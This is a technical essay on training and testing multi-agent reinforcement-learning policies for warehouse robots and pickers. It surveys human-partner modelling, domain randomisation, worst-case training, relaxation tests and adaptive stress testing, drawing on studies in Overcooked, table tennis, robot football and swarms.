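One way to prepare a policy for real people is to train it with a model of human behaviour. In the *Overcooked* study by Carroll and colleagues, agents trained only with copies of themselves had difficulty with human partners. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why. In the competitive game, a player who expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a player who expects 8 points with a perfect partner gets only 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake.

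In the researchers' version of *Overcooked*, each soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking, and delivering it earns 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchen layouts. They split the games into two sets and trained a network on each to predict a player's next move. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a new person during testing.

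The imitations were crude and sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that worked out the best joint plan and revised it after every move. It did very well with a copy of itself but far worse with the imitation of a person, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally, and human play is much slower. The simulated AGVs in the Dematic and Edinburgh project may likewise learn to rely on their partners' speed, because the simulated pickers never slow down.

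The researchers then recruited 60 people online and assigned each person one type of agent for all five layouts. The agent trained with the human imitation scored higher than both agents trained without human data in three layouts, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, people scored higher with this agent than with another person.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the other agents. In one layout, those agents acted as if everyone would move either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. A score can therefore look acceptable because the person is making most of the adjustments. The agent trained with the imitation changed its route more often, but it could not learn to benefit from people's adaptation because its training partner never adapted.

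The imitation also behaved less predictably than a trained agent, so training with it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues do not rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to be the main reason because training with a population of different agents did not solve the problem.

### Improving the robot and the human model in turn

People may behave differently once a robot is present, so data collected beforehand can be misleading. But the robot needs a model of their behaviour before it is ready to work with them. *i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem using a robot arm that plays table tennis cooperatively, trying to keep each rally going as long as possible.

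The researchers first recorded a person hitting balls across the table with no robot playing. From this they built a simple model of the player, 16 numbers that give the ranges of the balls' starting positions, velocities and landing places. The robot trained in simulation with balls drawn from these ranges, then continued training with the real person. The researchers used the new shots to update the ranges and returned the robot to simulation, repeating the process for three rounds in total.

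The ranges changed substantially after the first round but much less after the second, which suggests that the recordings without a robot were a poor guide to real rallies. Records of people pushing carts may likewise be a poor guide to how they will work with AGVs.

Five non-professional players each trained their own robot policy and, for comparison, a second policy that had the same amount of practice with the player but went through simulation only once. The players did not know which policy they were testing.

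With the alternating method, rallies averaged 22 hits and the longest reached 150. Compared with the single round of simulation, rallies were about 70% longer for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players. But for the one advanced player, the single round worked much better. Abeyruwan and colleagues suggest that the robot's fast returns led the player to hit even faster ones with topspin, which their simulator did not model, but they could not fully explain the result. Across all five players, the average improvement was only about 9%, partly because the advanced player's long rallies had a large effect on the average.

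The better human model seems to account for much of the benefit. In a further test, policies that trained from the start with a late version of the model did about as well with beginners and intermediate players, using 35% of the practice with a real person. The alternating method also transferred better to people the robot had not practised with, keeping about 70% of its performance, compared with 30% for the single-round method.

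Training and testing all three policies took about 20 hours per person, so four of the five players were among the paper's authors. The percentages are uncertain because there were so few players and only one policy per player for each method. The human model also leaves out stamina, skill and intention. It describes where a player's shots go but not how they might change after an hour.

### Partners with their own preferences

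Later work in *Overcooked* adds partners who don't simply try to maximise the score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who disliked onions collected only tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all maximised the score ignored this and added onions, which made worthless mixed soups. The paper therefore adds training partners whose preferences lower their score. The warehouse equivalent might be a picker who avoids a cold aisle or prefers to finish one area before moving on.

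*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents with partners that have different habits, such as moving around the kitchen in different directions. In a test with 25 people in one layout, the paper's agent was the only one of four to do better than an expert human partner, though the evidence for a difference was fairly weak ($p = 0.045$). *CooT* (2025) studies agents that adjust to a partner during play, and each person in its test plays with seven agents in each of three layouts.

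Other methods rely partly on simulated people for testing. *BCR-DRL* (2024) uses imitations learned from human games and an artificial partner whose timing and behaviour vary at random. Varying the timing makes the partner somewhat more realistic, but it still tests a policy only against variation that its designer thought of. The games are also short, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over a shift or learning over weeks.

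### Worker welfare as a missing cost

The Dematic and Edinburgh project trains policies to raise the pick rate, which benefits operators because the same staff can complete more orders. Krnjaic and colleagues cite a commonly quoted estimate that order picking accounts for about 55% of a warehouse's operating costs.

Krnjaic and colleagues also warn that the extra walking and reduced idle time could harm human pickers and raise maintenance costs for robotic ones. They suggest that the policy sends pickers towards a likely pick, then redirects them when conditions change. Since simulated pickers must finish each trip, a person following these instructions might walk all the way to a shelf before being redirected. The researchers say customers need a way to balance performance against the burden on workers.

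One option is to maximise

$$K - \lambda D$$

where $K$ is the number of lines picked per hour, $D$ is the total distance that all pickers walk per hour in kilometres, and $\lambda$ is the number of lines the operator would give up to avoid one kilometre of walking. Using the same estimates as for fatigue, but without any slowdown, the best learned policy completes about 284 more lines than Follow Me in an eight-hour shift, while its eight pickers together walk about 49 kilometres further. That is just under six extra lines per extra kilometre. An operator who would give up more than six lines to avoid a kilometre of walking should prefer Follow Me to this policy, although a policy retrained with the penalty might do better than either.

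Researchers have added a similar penalty to picking in shops. In *Playing hide and seek* (2023), a learned policy collects goods for online orders and avoids crowded areas to stay out of customers' way. It still picks a competitive number of products, and the retailer can adjust the balance between picking and avoiding customers.

Walking distance is only part of the burden on workers, however. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study in which Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, with a sharp increase in busy periods. Some who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting". The comparison does not isolate the effect of any scheduling policy, but it suggests that a penalty on walking alone could fail to account for injuries from the pace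 or repetition of the work.

Operators may also have a commercial reason to account for workers' welfare. Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster (2023) note in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers* that warehouse workers are increasingly hard to recruit and retain. If a policy raises the pick rate but makes more people leave, the warehouse has to replace experienced pickers with new ones, who take longer to pick each order line.

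## Training policies to tolerate simulator error

Nobody knows in advance how often workers will block an aisle or how much a picker will slow down during a shift. Engineers can measure these values and correct the simulator, or they can train a policy that works across a range of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends doing both, starting with the measurements.

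### Calibrating the simulator

*Calibration*, or system identification, means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches data from the real system. For example, a warehouse operator could time a sample of walks and picks and use the results to replace the simulator's assumptions of a single walking speed and instant loading.

The amount of data this takes depends on the decision. In the two-aisle example, the near aisle is the better choice if the chance of a blockage is below 25%. If pickers find it blocked on 20 of 100 trips, the 95% confidence interval is about 12–28%, which includes 25%, so either aisle could be better. With 80 blockages in 400 trips, the interval narrows to about 16–24%, which is entirely below 25% and favours the near aisle.

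The chance of a blockage also depends on where the policy sends people, so someone will have to measure it again after changing the policy, much as the table-tennis researchers kept updating their model of the player. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that robot parts wear in ways that simulators seldom capture, so a calibration can also go out of date even if the policy stays the same.

Calibration can adjust only the parameters a simulator has. If simulated workers pass through each other, a designer could lower everyone's walking speed until the average trip time matched the real one. But workers would still move through busy aisles as fast as quiet ones, so training would give the policy no incentive to avoid busy aisles.

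### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's parameters at random during training. In a slightly simplified notation, *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the simulator parameters $\xi$, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the return of a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$. Using many draws of $\xi$ also reduces simulation optimisation bias.

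Suppose a designer knows only that the chance of a blockage in the near aisle is between 0 and 80%, and draws it uniformly from that range. The mean chance is 40%, so the near aisle takes 36 seconds on average and the far one takes 30. A policy that cannot observe the chance of a blockage learns to choose the far aisle every time. If the real chance is 10%, the near aisle would take only 24 seconds on average, so the wide range has made the policy too cautious and it wastes an average of 6 seconds per trip.

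A policy with a memory of recent trips could do better, because it could estimate the chance of a blockage and choose accordingly. Given the exact chance, it would average 28.4 seconds per trip across the whole range. Randomisation can therefore teach a policy to adapt, but only if its observations contain the information it needs. The worker networks in the Dematic and Edinburgh project apparently have no memory, so they would probably learn to be cautious instead.

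*GzDRL* (2026) measures the trade-off using two policies trained to make a simulated drone balance a pendulum. One was trained with fixed values for the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times, and the other with values that varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with variation earned 7% less reward during training, but 46% more in 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters. Because the tests were also in simulation, they show that the policy tolerates this kind of variation but not whether it would work on a real drone.

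A middle range can work better than a narrow or wide one. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a walking robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. The errors in its sideways and turning speeds hardly differed between ranges.

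In *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real*, Candela, Parada and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with a team of three small robot cars. The cars had to drive round a track quickly without leaving it or hitting each other or three parked cars. The researchers randomised five steering and motor parameters. For example, they fixed the gain at 1 for one policy, varied it from 0.8 to 1.2 for another, and varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 for a third. They ran each policy 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the physical cars.

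The policy trained without randomisation earned the most reward in simulation but the least of the three on the physical track. The policy trained with the medium range earned the most there, almost twice the reward of a hand-written driving rule. The policy trained with the wide range drove slowest but collided and left the track least often. In this study, the penalty for a collision step equalled the reward for one second of driving at the top speed of 0.5 metres per second. An operator who gave collisions more weight than that might well prefer the slower policy.

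Duckietown, the project that makes the cars, describes the same study on a page titled *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving*. According to the abstract there, randomisation can reduce the reality gap by 90%. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better driving, because a policy that drives equally badly in simulation and on the track has no gap. The page also mentions varied lighting and lane markings, but the 2022 paper lists only the steering and motor parameters. Its cars got their positions from motion-capture cameras, so lighting would have mattered little.

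A designer with operating records can fit the distribution of simulator parameters to them instead of guessing a range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies this approach. It cites an earlier guarantee for evenly drawn parameters that loosens slightly faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling that number makes the guarantee more than eight times as loose. One reason is that drawing evenly includes simulators that the operating records could rule out.

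### Randomising the team

For warehouse policies, it is probably most useful to vary parameters of the team and the traffic rather than the motors. Each parameter varied requires another change to the training.

| Parameter | How to vary it | What else the training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Remove workers for whole episodes and partway through | A network that accepts teams of different sizes and receives notice of absences |
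| Pace | Give each picker a different walking speed and handling time | Each picker's recent pace as an input |
| Blocking delay | Add a delay that grows with the number of workers in an aisle | Delays that match the headcount |
| Decision interval | Draw a new interval for each episode | A discount factor and time penalty converted to the new interval |

Researchers have partly tried two of these in other settings, by training the StarCraft agents with crashes and the exploring robots with random delays between decisions.

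A policy trained with events at realistic frequencies can get very little practice in rare situations. If each of 24 workers has an independent 2% chance of missing an episode, four or more are absent in only about 12 of 10,000 episodes. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a range is of little use if it contains the true value but the distribution almost never produces it. A designer may therefore want to make severe shortages more common in training than at the site, especially since real absences cluster.

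The parameter values must also be plausible in combination. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy can learn the wrong things from implausible combinations. For example, drawing headcount and blocking delay independently would produce some episodes with crowded aisles and no delays, and others with long delays in an almost empty building. A policy might learn from these episodes that crowding and waiting are unrelated.

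Larger teams need more randomisation because their members can differ from one another. Five possible values for each of four team-wide parameters give 625 combinations. If each of eight pickers can also work at one of five paces, there are 390,625 combinations of paces alone. A network needs to encounter only a subset of these combinations, but the subset must be varied enough for it to learn a pattern that covers the rest.

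Differences between robots can also stop a shared policy from learning. Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 30 robot arms that each practised reaching for an object and pooled their experience to train one network. They added errors to 5, 15 or 25 of the arms. Fixed errors of 5 millimetres did little harm, even when half the arms had them. When half the arms had errors of 15 millimetres, training succeeded if the errors were in sensing but failed if they were in movement. Training also failed when 25 arms each had a different error.

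The arms did not work together on a task, and the researchers did not test the policies on physical arms. A warehouse that trains one network for all its pickers could still have a similar problem. If some pickers are much slower than others and the network has no information about which ones, it has to learn one rule for all of them.

### Preparing for the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises the average return. *Worst-case training* maximises the return under the least favourable parameters in a chosen set $\Xi$:

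$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\theta, \xi)$$

If the chance of a blockage in the near aisle varies evenly from 0 to 40%, the average chance is 20% and the near aisle takes 28 seconds on average, so domain randomisation favours it. Worst-case training uses the 40% case, where the near aisle takes 36 seconds, so it favours the far aisle. It guarantees a minimum level of performance in every building in the set, but a single extreme value can determine how the policy behaves in ordinary buildings.

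One way to train for bad cases is to have a second program search for them. Mguni and colleagues did this with a program that learned which agent to disable. The search needs a limit, such as their penalty for each fault, or the agents might face a task that no policy could do well.

Worst-case training still protects only against conditions in the set. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which domain randomisation produces a policy that breaks a safety limit, however close the training simulators are to the real environment. The action with the higher reward meets the limit in every training simulator but slightly exceeds it in reality. Suppose a warehouse limits pickers to 12 kilometres of walking per shift. If every simulator predicts 11.9 kilometres for a policy and the real figure is 12.1, neither the average nor the worst simulated case reveals the violation. Training with a limit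 of 11 kilometres would leave some room for error but would lower the pick rate.

### Adding detail in stages

Randomising simulator conditions over a wide range can make training fail before the policy has learned the basic task. The method in *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore starts with normal conditions and widens the ranges only once the policy's success rate is high enough. Automatic domain randomisation similarly widens each range whenever the policy meets a performance target within the current one.

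The same approach could be used to add collisions to the Dematic simulator. Training could begin with workers passing through each other, then add short blocking delays and gradually lengthen them. The pickers would already have learned to meet AGVs by the time the delays appeared, so they would have an incentive to learn to queue. However, they might keep habits from the easy stage, such as all using the near aisle, because policies usually explore less as training goes on.

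A designer can also use a detailed simulator to find difficult situations and a fast one to train policies on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, did this for robots that build structures from blocks and ramps. All the robots finished each action together in the fast simulator, but in the detailed one, as in reality, a robot might still be turning when its teammates were ready for their next actions.

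The researchers first trained policies in the fast simulator, then ran them in the detailed one and recorded the situations that arose. They used 15 of these situations as starting points for further training in the fast simulator. For comparison, they tried a form of domain randomisation that replaced 30% of the robots' actions with a stop. In the competitive task, two teams had to build with too few parts for both to finish, and a run counted as a success if either team finished.

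| Training method | Building task, fast simulator | Building task, detailed simulator | Competition, detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Random stops | 90.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| New starting points | 98.5% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Both | 99.4% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Each figure for the detailed simulator comes from only 30 episodes, and results varied considerably between training runs. The new starting points also had an advantage over random stops because they came from the simulator used for the test. Physical robots carried out both tasks, but the paper gives no success rates for them. The method is still attractive for a warehouse because a slow simulator has to supply only a few difficult situations instead of millions of training steps. However, retraining uses the fast simulator's rules. If workers in that simulator could walk through each other, a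 policy could practise starting from a traffic jam but would not learn how to clear one.

### Football in a crude simulator

Labiosa and Hanna, in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, tested how much detail a simulator needs for training robot footballers. Their abstract simulator has no collision dynamics between robots, like a warehouse simulator with pass-through. The robots are rectangles that move exactly as the policy directs, and the ball slows at a fixed rate. The simulator runs 30 times as fast as a detailed one from B-Human, a team that has won the RoboCup robot football competition.

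The policy decides only where a robot should move and when it should kick. On the physical NAO humanoids, B-Human's existing software located the ball and controlled the legs.

The full training method matched the simulated walking and turning speeds to those of the real robots and made the ball move unpredictably when a robot pushed it. It also used the fourfold robot size and half-width goal mentioned earlier, and made kicks instantaneous, although a real kick takes about a second.

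Two robots then tried to score from three starting positions on an empty field and from three others with a motionless defender. The table gives the number of successes in ten physical trials from each position, for the full method and for versions with one change each.

| Starting position | Full method | Walking speed too high | Realistic robot size | No ball-contact noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
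| Empty field 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty field 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Empty field 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Defender 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Defender 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 50 | 37 | 31 | 17 |

Removing noise from the simulator reduced performance the most. Labiosa and Hanna write that the policy trained without it failed nine times out of ten in both tasks, but their table shows nine successes from one position. In a simulator without noise, a push sends the ball exactly where it is aimed, so the robots learned to push the ball instead of kicking it, and they kicked only once in all the physical trials.

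Noise helped because it corrected a specific error. But when the researchers also added noise to the robots' observations, average success in B-Human's detailed simulator fell from 95% to 81% on the empty field and from 81% to 24% with a defender. They suggest that the robots' own software already located objects well enough, so the extra noise only made the ball harder to find.

The oversized robots are the main evidence that policies trained with less realism can transfer better. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that larger robots learned to keep further away from others. This fits the results in the detailed simulator, where training with realistically sized robots cut average success from 81% to 40% with a defender, but only from 95% to 76% without one. The physical results fit less well, because successes fell only from 23 to 21 out of 30 with a defender, but from 27 to 10 without one, when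 the only other robot was a teammate.

Another possible reason is that a larger robot can touch the ball from further away, which makes early success more likely and gives the team more practice at playing together. If so, the unrealistic size mainly helped the robots learn, and the policy transferred better because they had learned more teamwork. Gradually shrinking the robots to their real size during training might then work even better, but the study did not test this.

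The results are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of up to 40 percentage points either way for a single position. The teamwork was basic. In the detailed simulator, the learned policies succeeded about as often as B-Human's hand-written ones (88% versus 91%) but took longer to score from every position.

### How much detail a policy needs

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues make a broader case for simple simulators in *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022). They trained policies to steer four-legged robots through buildings using a depth camera. The simple simulator moved the robot's body directly to its next position once per second, while the detailed one computed forces and leg movements 240 times per second.

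The researchers then tested the policies on Spot, a commercial robot from Boston Dynamics, in a furnished lobby. Policies trained with simple motion reached the goal in all 15 trials. Policies trained with detailed motion succeeded in 40% or about 67% of trials, depending on the simulator. With policies from one of the simulators, Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle about 3 times per trip after training with simple motion and 41 times after training with detailed motion.

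Speed was one reason. In a comparison on another robot, the simple simulator supplied 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one supplied 50 million in seven. Fast physics engines on graphics processors have probably weakened this argument since 2022. The other reason was that the policies came to depend on details of the simulated legs, a problem that faster computers would not fix. One robot's policy succeeded in 50% of trips in the detailed simulator where it had trained, but in only 22% in another detailed simulator.

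Simple motion worked because Boston Dynamics' own controller moved the legs. The policy chose only a direction and speed, so simulating the legs inaccurately could introduce errors into its training without adding anything it needed to learn. Truong and colleagues accept that a policy needs detailed physics if it controls walking or handles objects with fingers.

Neither study supports leaving out details that affect the policy's own decisions. In the football study, setting the simulated walking speed too high reduced physical successes from 50 to 37 out of 60. Setting it too low reduced average success with a defender from 81% to about 1% in the detailed simulator. Truong and colleagues used a strict collision rule in their simple simulator, so a robot that would have hit a wall stayed where it was instead of sliding along it. They also used 6,000 samples to measure how far Spot's movements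 differed from its commands, and trained further policies with random errors of the same size. With these policies, Spot still reached every goal, and its path-efficiency score rose from 83% to as much as 89%.

These results suggest that a simulator for training a warehouse policy to choose destinations can model wheels and legs crudely but should model travel times and queues accurately. The Dematic simulator omits queues as well as wheels.

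A separate controller can also take over when the learned policy is unreliable. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a hand-written rule to switch from the policy to conventional control when simulation is likely to differ greatly from reality. The designer has to identify those situations beforehand. Dividing the work this way also makes the policy depend on the other software. Some of the football robots' failures occurred because they did not detect the defender, which better policy training could not have fixed.

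### Correcting a simulator that leaves things out

*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) explains why calibration and domain randomisation may not be enough for an abstract simulator. These methods usually assume that the simulator describes the same situations as the real system but has some wrong parameter values. An abstract simulator treats some different situations as the same. For example, if it records only a humanoid robot's position and speed, a steady robot looks the same as one about to fall, although they need different actions.

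The history can help distinguish the two, because a robot that has just changed direction sharply is more likely to be unsteady. The method, ASTRA, therefore learns corrections from sequences of events. For each recorded step on the real robot, it puts the simulator in the matching simplified state and applies the same action. A network with memory then learns to correct the simulator's prediction. The network also learns to predict the reward and its own next internal state, which helps its memory keep information that matters for the task. The policy trains in the corrected simulator and uses the same memory.

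Deng and colleagues report successful transfer to a NAO robot, and from simple to detailed simulators for navigation and humanoid walking. Other methods, including a strong form of domain randomisation, failed on these tasks.

A warehouse simulator might predict 30 seconds for a trip that took 70. Several slow trips through the same aisle in the last few minutes could indicate a blockage that the workers' current positions may not reveal. A correction based on that history could add realistic delays without a detailed model of how people pass each other. But it would learn only from recorded traffic, so it could still underestimate the delays if a new policy sent everyone to the same aisle.

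## Testing a policy by relaxing the simulator's assumptions

A *relaxation test* runs a trained policy, without retraining it, in a simulator with one or more of the original assumptions removed. The test needs no robots, so a warehouse operator can check whether a policy depends on a simplification before installing the policy. Krnjaic and colleagues report no such test in version 1 of their paper. No test of their policies appears to have been published since then, though Dematic may have run one privately.

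### The procedure

1. List every assumption, including those that appear only in the simulator's code.
2. Build a switch for each one, so that it can be turned off while everything else stays the same.
3. Freeze the policy by saving its network and stopping all learning.
4. Run the policy and the hand-written rules in the original simulator, then run them all again with each switch thrown.
5. Record the pick rate, waiting time, distance travelled, number of deadlocks and ranking of the controllers.

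The second step takes the most work, because each assumption needs a replacement. If workers can no longer pass through each other, for example, the simulator needs a rule for who waits when two meet. Some changes also affect the policy's inputs. If pickers can go home, the tester has to decide what location to give the policy for a picker who has left.

The GRACE simulator of Zang and colleagues is a good model for building switches that relax a simulator's assumptions. It uses fixed rules to convert one task into a grid, a route network or a continuous floor, and calculates the same measures for each. It reproduces a run exactly when given the same task, settings and random seeds.

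The hand-written rules serve as a control. If blocking reduces every controller's pick rate by about 15%, the warehouse has probably become harder to work in. If the learned policy's pick rate falls by 30% and the rules' by only 10%, the policy may depend on pass-through. This evidence is only suggestive, since some rules may naturally cope better with narrow aisles.

### Two reasons for a drop

Retraining can separate the two explanations. Let $S$ be the original simulator and $R$ the relaxed one. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_R$ are policies trained in each by the same method, and $J_R(\pi_S)$ is the performance of $\pi_S$ in $R$. Then

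$$J_S(\pi_S) - J_R(\pi_S) = \underbrace{J_S(\pi_S) - J_R(\pi_R)}_{\text{harder task}} + \underbrace{J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_S)}_{\text{misled policy}}$$

The equation always holds because $J_R(\pi_R)$ cancels. If $R$ were the real warehouse, the absolute value of the left side would be the performance gap that Aljalbout and colleagues define.

Suppose a learned policy completes 1,000 order-lines an hour in the original simulator and 780 when workers can block each other, while a policy retrained with blocking completes 860. The harder task accounts for 140 of the 220 lines lost, and training without blocking accounts for the other 80. Suppose also that adding blocking reduces Follow Me from 940 lines an hour to 820. Testing the learned policy only without retraining would favour Follow Me, 820 to 780, but the retrained policy beats Follow Me by 40 lines an hour.

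In the two-aisle example, the harder task accounts for the whole drop if the chance of a blockage is 20%, but only half of it if the chance is 50%.

In Kadian and colleagues' larger simulated navigation test, turning sliding off lowered the average SPL of policies trained with it by 0.27. Policies trained without sliding scored 0.12 higher under the same conditions. This suggests that about 0.12 of the drop came from training with sliding and the other 0.15 from the harder task. The split is approximate because the two groups also trained with different motor errors.

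The comparison of motion models by Yan and colleagues measured something close to the second term, although planners need no retraining.

Retraining can fail, as it did when extra realism stopped the football robots from learning teamwork. $\pi_R$ may then do worse than $\pi_S$ in the relaxed simulator, which makes the second term negative. This doesn't prove that the original training was sound, because retraining may have missed a better policy for $R$. Giving $\pi_R$ more training than $\pi_S$ can also inflate the second term, so both policies should have the same number of episodes.

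The first term can also be negative, because some relaxations make the task easier. For example, a shorter decision step reduces the time workers wait for a new destination.

Relaxing an assumption may make the task impossible for any controller. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an unsolvable test case gives no information about a policy's quality. If half the pickers leave and every controller misses its deadline, the learned policy's failure is not a reason to reject it.

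### Assumptions that interact

Testing six assumptions one at a time takes just seven runs, including one in the original simulator, but it misses effects that appear only when two assumptions change together.

In the earlier scaling calculation, for example, restoring full-length walks alone leaves HSNAC's lead over Pick, Don't Move unchanged. Adding ten seconds of handling alone reduces the lead to 16.7%, but making both changes gives a lead of 20.5%. Someone who tested the changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that the scale of the building doesn't matter.

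Six on/off assumptions have $2^6 = 64$ combinations. A *fractional factorial design* tests only 16 of them. The tester runs every combination of four assumptions, A to D, and sets the other two, E and F, by rule. E is off whenever an odd number of A, B and C are off, and F is off whenever an odd number of B, C and D are off.

Each assumption is then on in eight runs and off in eight, so its average effect is the difference between the two eight-run averages. Interactions between pairs of assumptions do not distort these estimates, though interactions among three can. However, the pairwise interactions are mixed up with each other, so distinguishing the interaction of A and B from that of C and E, for instance, requires a few more runs.

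### Using a second simulator to predict failures

*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) provides evidence about how well such tests predict the performance of real robot swarms. It collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. Eighteen design methods had produced the controllers for 45 missions, such as gathering on a black patch or carrying virtual items to a nest. All of them came from the same simulator, and each had been tested on e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots.

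Ligot and Birattari reran every controller in a *pseudo-reality*, a second simulator that stands in for the real world. It differed from the first only in its noise settings. For example, the random error in wheel speed was three times as large, and the possible error in light readings rose from 0.05 to 0.90. They had found these settings by trial and error, looking for ones that reproduced a known rank reversal between two design methods. They also tried settings drawn at random from a range.

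The table compares each simulator's predictions with the physical results. The paper reports squared errors, so the first row gives their square roots. The other rows give the share of pairs in which the simulator correctly identified the better controller.

| | Original simulator | Fixed pseudo-reality | One random pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in predicted performance | 100% | 51% | 64% |
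| All pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Pairs from the same family of methods | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Pairs from different families | 51% | 67% | 60% |

The families were neural networks, controllers assembled automatically from ready-made behaviours, and controllers designed by people. For neural networks, the median error was about 510% in the original simulator and 100% in the fixed pseudo-reality. For the other two families, the original simulator was already fairly accurate and the pseudo-reality made little difference.

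A second simulator therefore helped detect fragile types of controller but was no better than guessing at ranking similar ones. Hasselmann likewise reports that a ranking of neural-network methods in simulation disappeared on real robots. For a warehouse, this suggests that a comparison between a learned policy and Follow Me deserves more confidence than one between two learned policies. But the analogy is loose, because the swarm tests changed sensor and motor noise, whereas a warehouse test would change the task itself.

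Taking the median prediction across 50 random pseudo-realities reduced the median error from 64% to about 54%, but the results with 10 were not significantly different.

Greater realism does not explain why the pseudo-reality predicted better. Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and ran them on 20 e-puck robots. Neural networks lost 81% of their simulated performance if designed in the original simulator and 86% if designed in the pseudo-reality. The modular controllers lost 29% and 25%, respectively. They conclude that controllers overfit the simulator they are designed in, so a test in a different one is informative even if it is no closer to reality.

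*On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) reports that moving controllers from one simulator to another produced both a drop in performance and a rank reversal. *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* later drew the second simulator's settings at random around those of the first. The drop still occurred, so it did not depend on the hand-picked settings of the 2018 experiments.

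### Finding the breaking point

A switch tests only one alternative to an assumption, such as ten seconds of handling time instead of none. A *sweep* varies the value gradually to find the point where the policy fails or another controller outperforms it.

The figures in version 1 give a rough estimate of how much blocking would erase HSNAC's lead over Pick, Don't Move. HSNAC finished an episode about 298 seconds sooner, or 895 seconds sooner with full-length walks. If blocking delayed only HSNAC's pickers, because the others stay in their own zones, the 895-second lead would disappear at a delay of about 18 seconds for each of a picker's 50 lines. If the zoned pickers lost half as much time as HSNAC's, the lead would disappear when HSNAC's pickers lost about 36 seconds per line.

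Knowing a policy's breaking point reduces how much a site has to measure. If the observed delay is clearly about 5 seconds per line, the site doesn't need to know whether it is 4 or 6.

Repeatedly halving the range can locate a breaking point between 0 and 40 seconds to within a second in six tests. This works only if the ranking changes once as the delay grows. Some search methods make a similar assumption when several values vary together. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), adaptive random testing assumes that failing cases lie next to each other, as do passing ones. The paper's own method starts with the values that make the task hardest. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a model to predict which scenarios will fail, corrects it as results come in, and uses it to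 choose the next tests.

### Searching for likely failures

Some failures happen only after a particular sequence of events, such as an AGV stopping in the corridor just as several others are about to enter it. Random test episodes may never produce that sequence. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for it.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the process. At each step a search program chooses what happens in the environment, and the controller under test then responds. The simulator returns the probability of the chosen events and whether a failure has occurred. If $x_t$ stands for the events at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state and $E$ for the set of states that count as failures, the search tries to solve

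$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid s_t) \qquad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

The probabilities keep the search from concentrating on improbable failures. Suppose an AGV has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the corridor, and each of two pickers has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving without notice. A deadlock that requires only the AGV to stop is ten times as likely as one that requires both pickers to leave, so the search would rank it higher.

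*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a test of an ACAS X prototype, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the system's developers. The researchers also used a version of the search that compares ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS. A warehouse could use the same kind of comparison to look for situations where the learned policy causes a deadlock but Follow Me does not.

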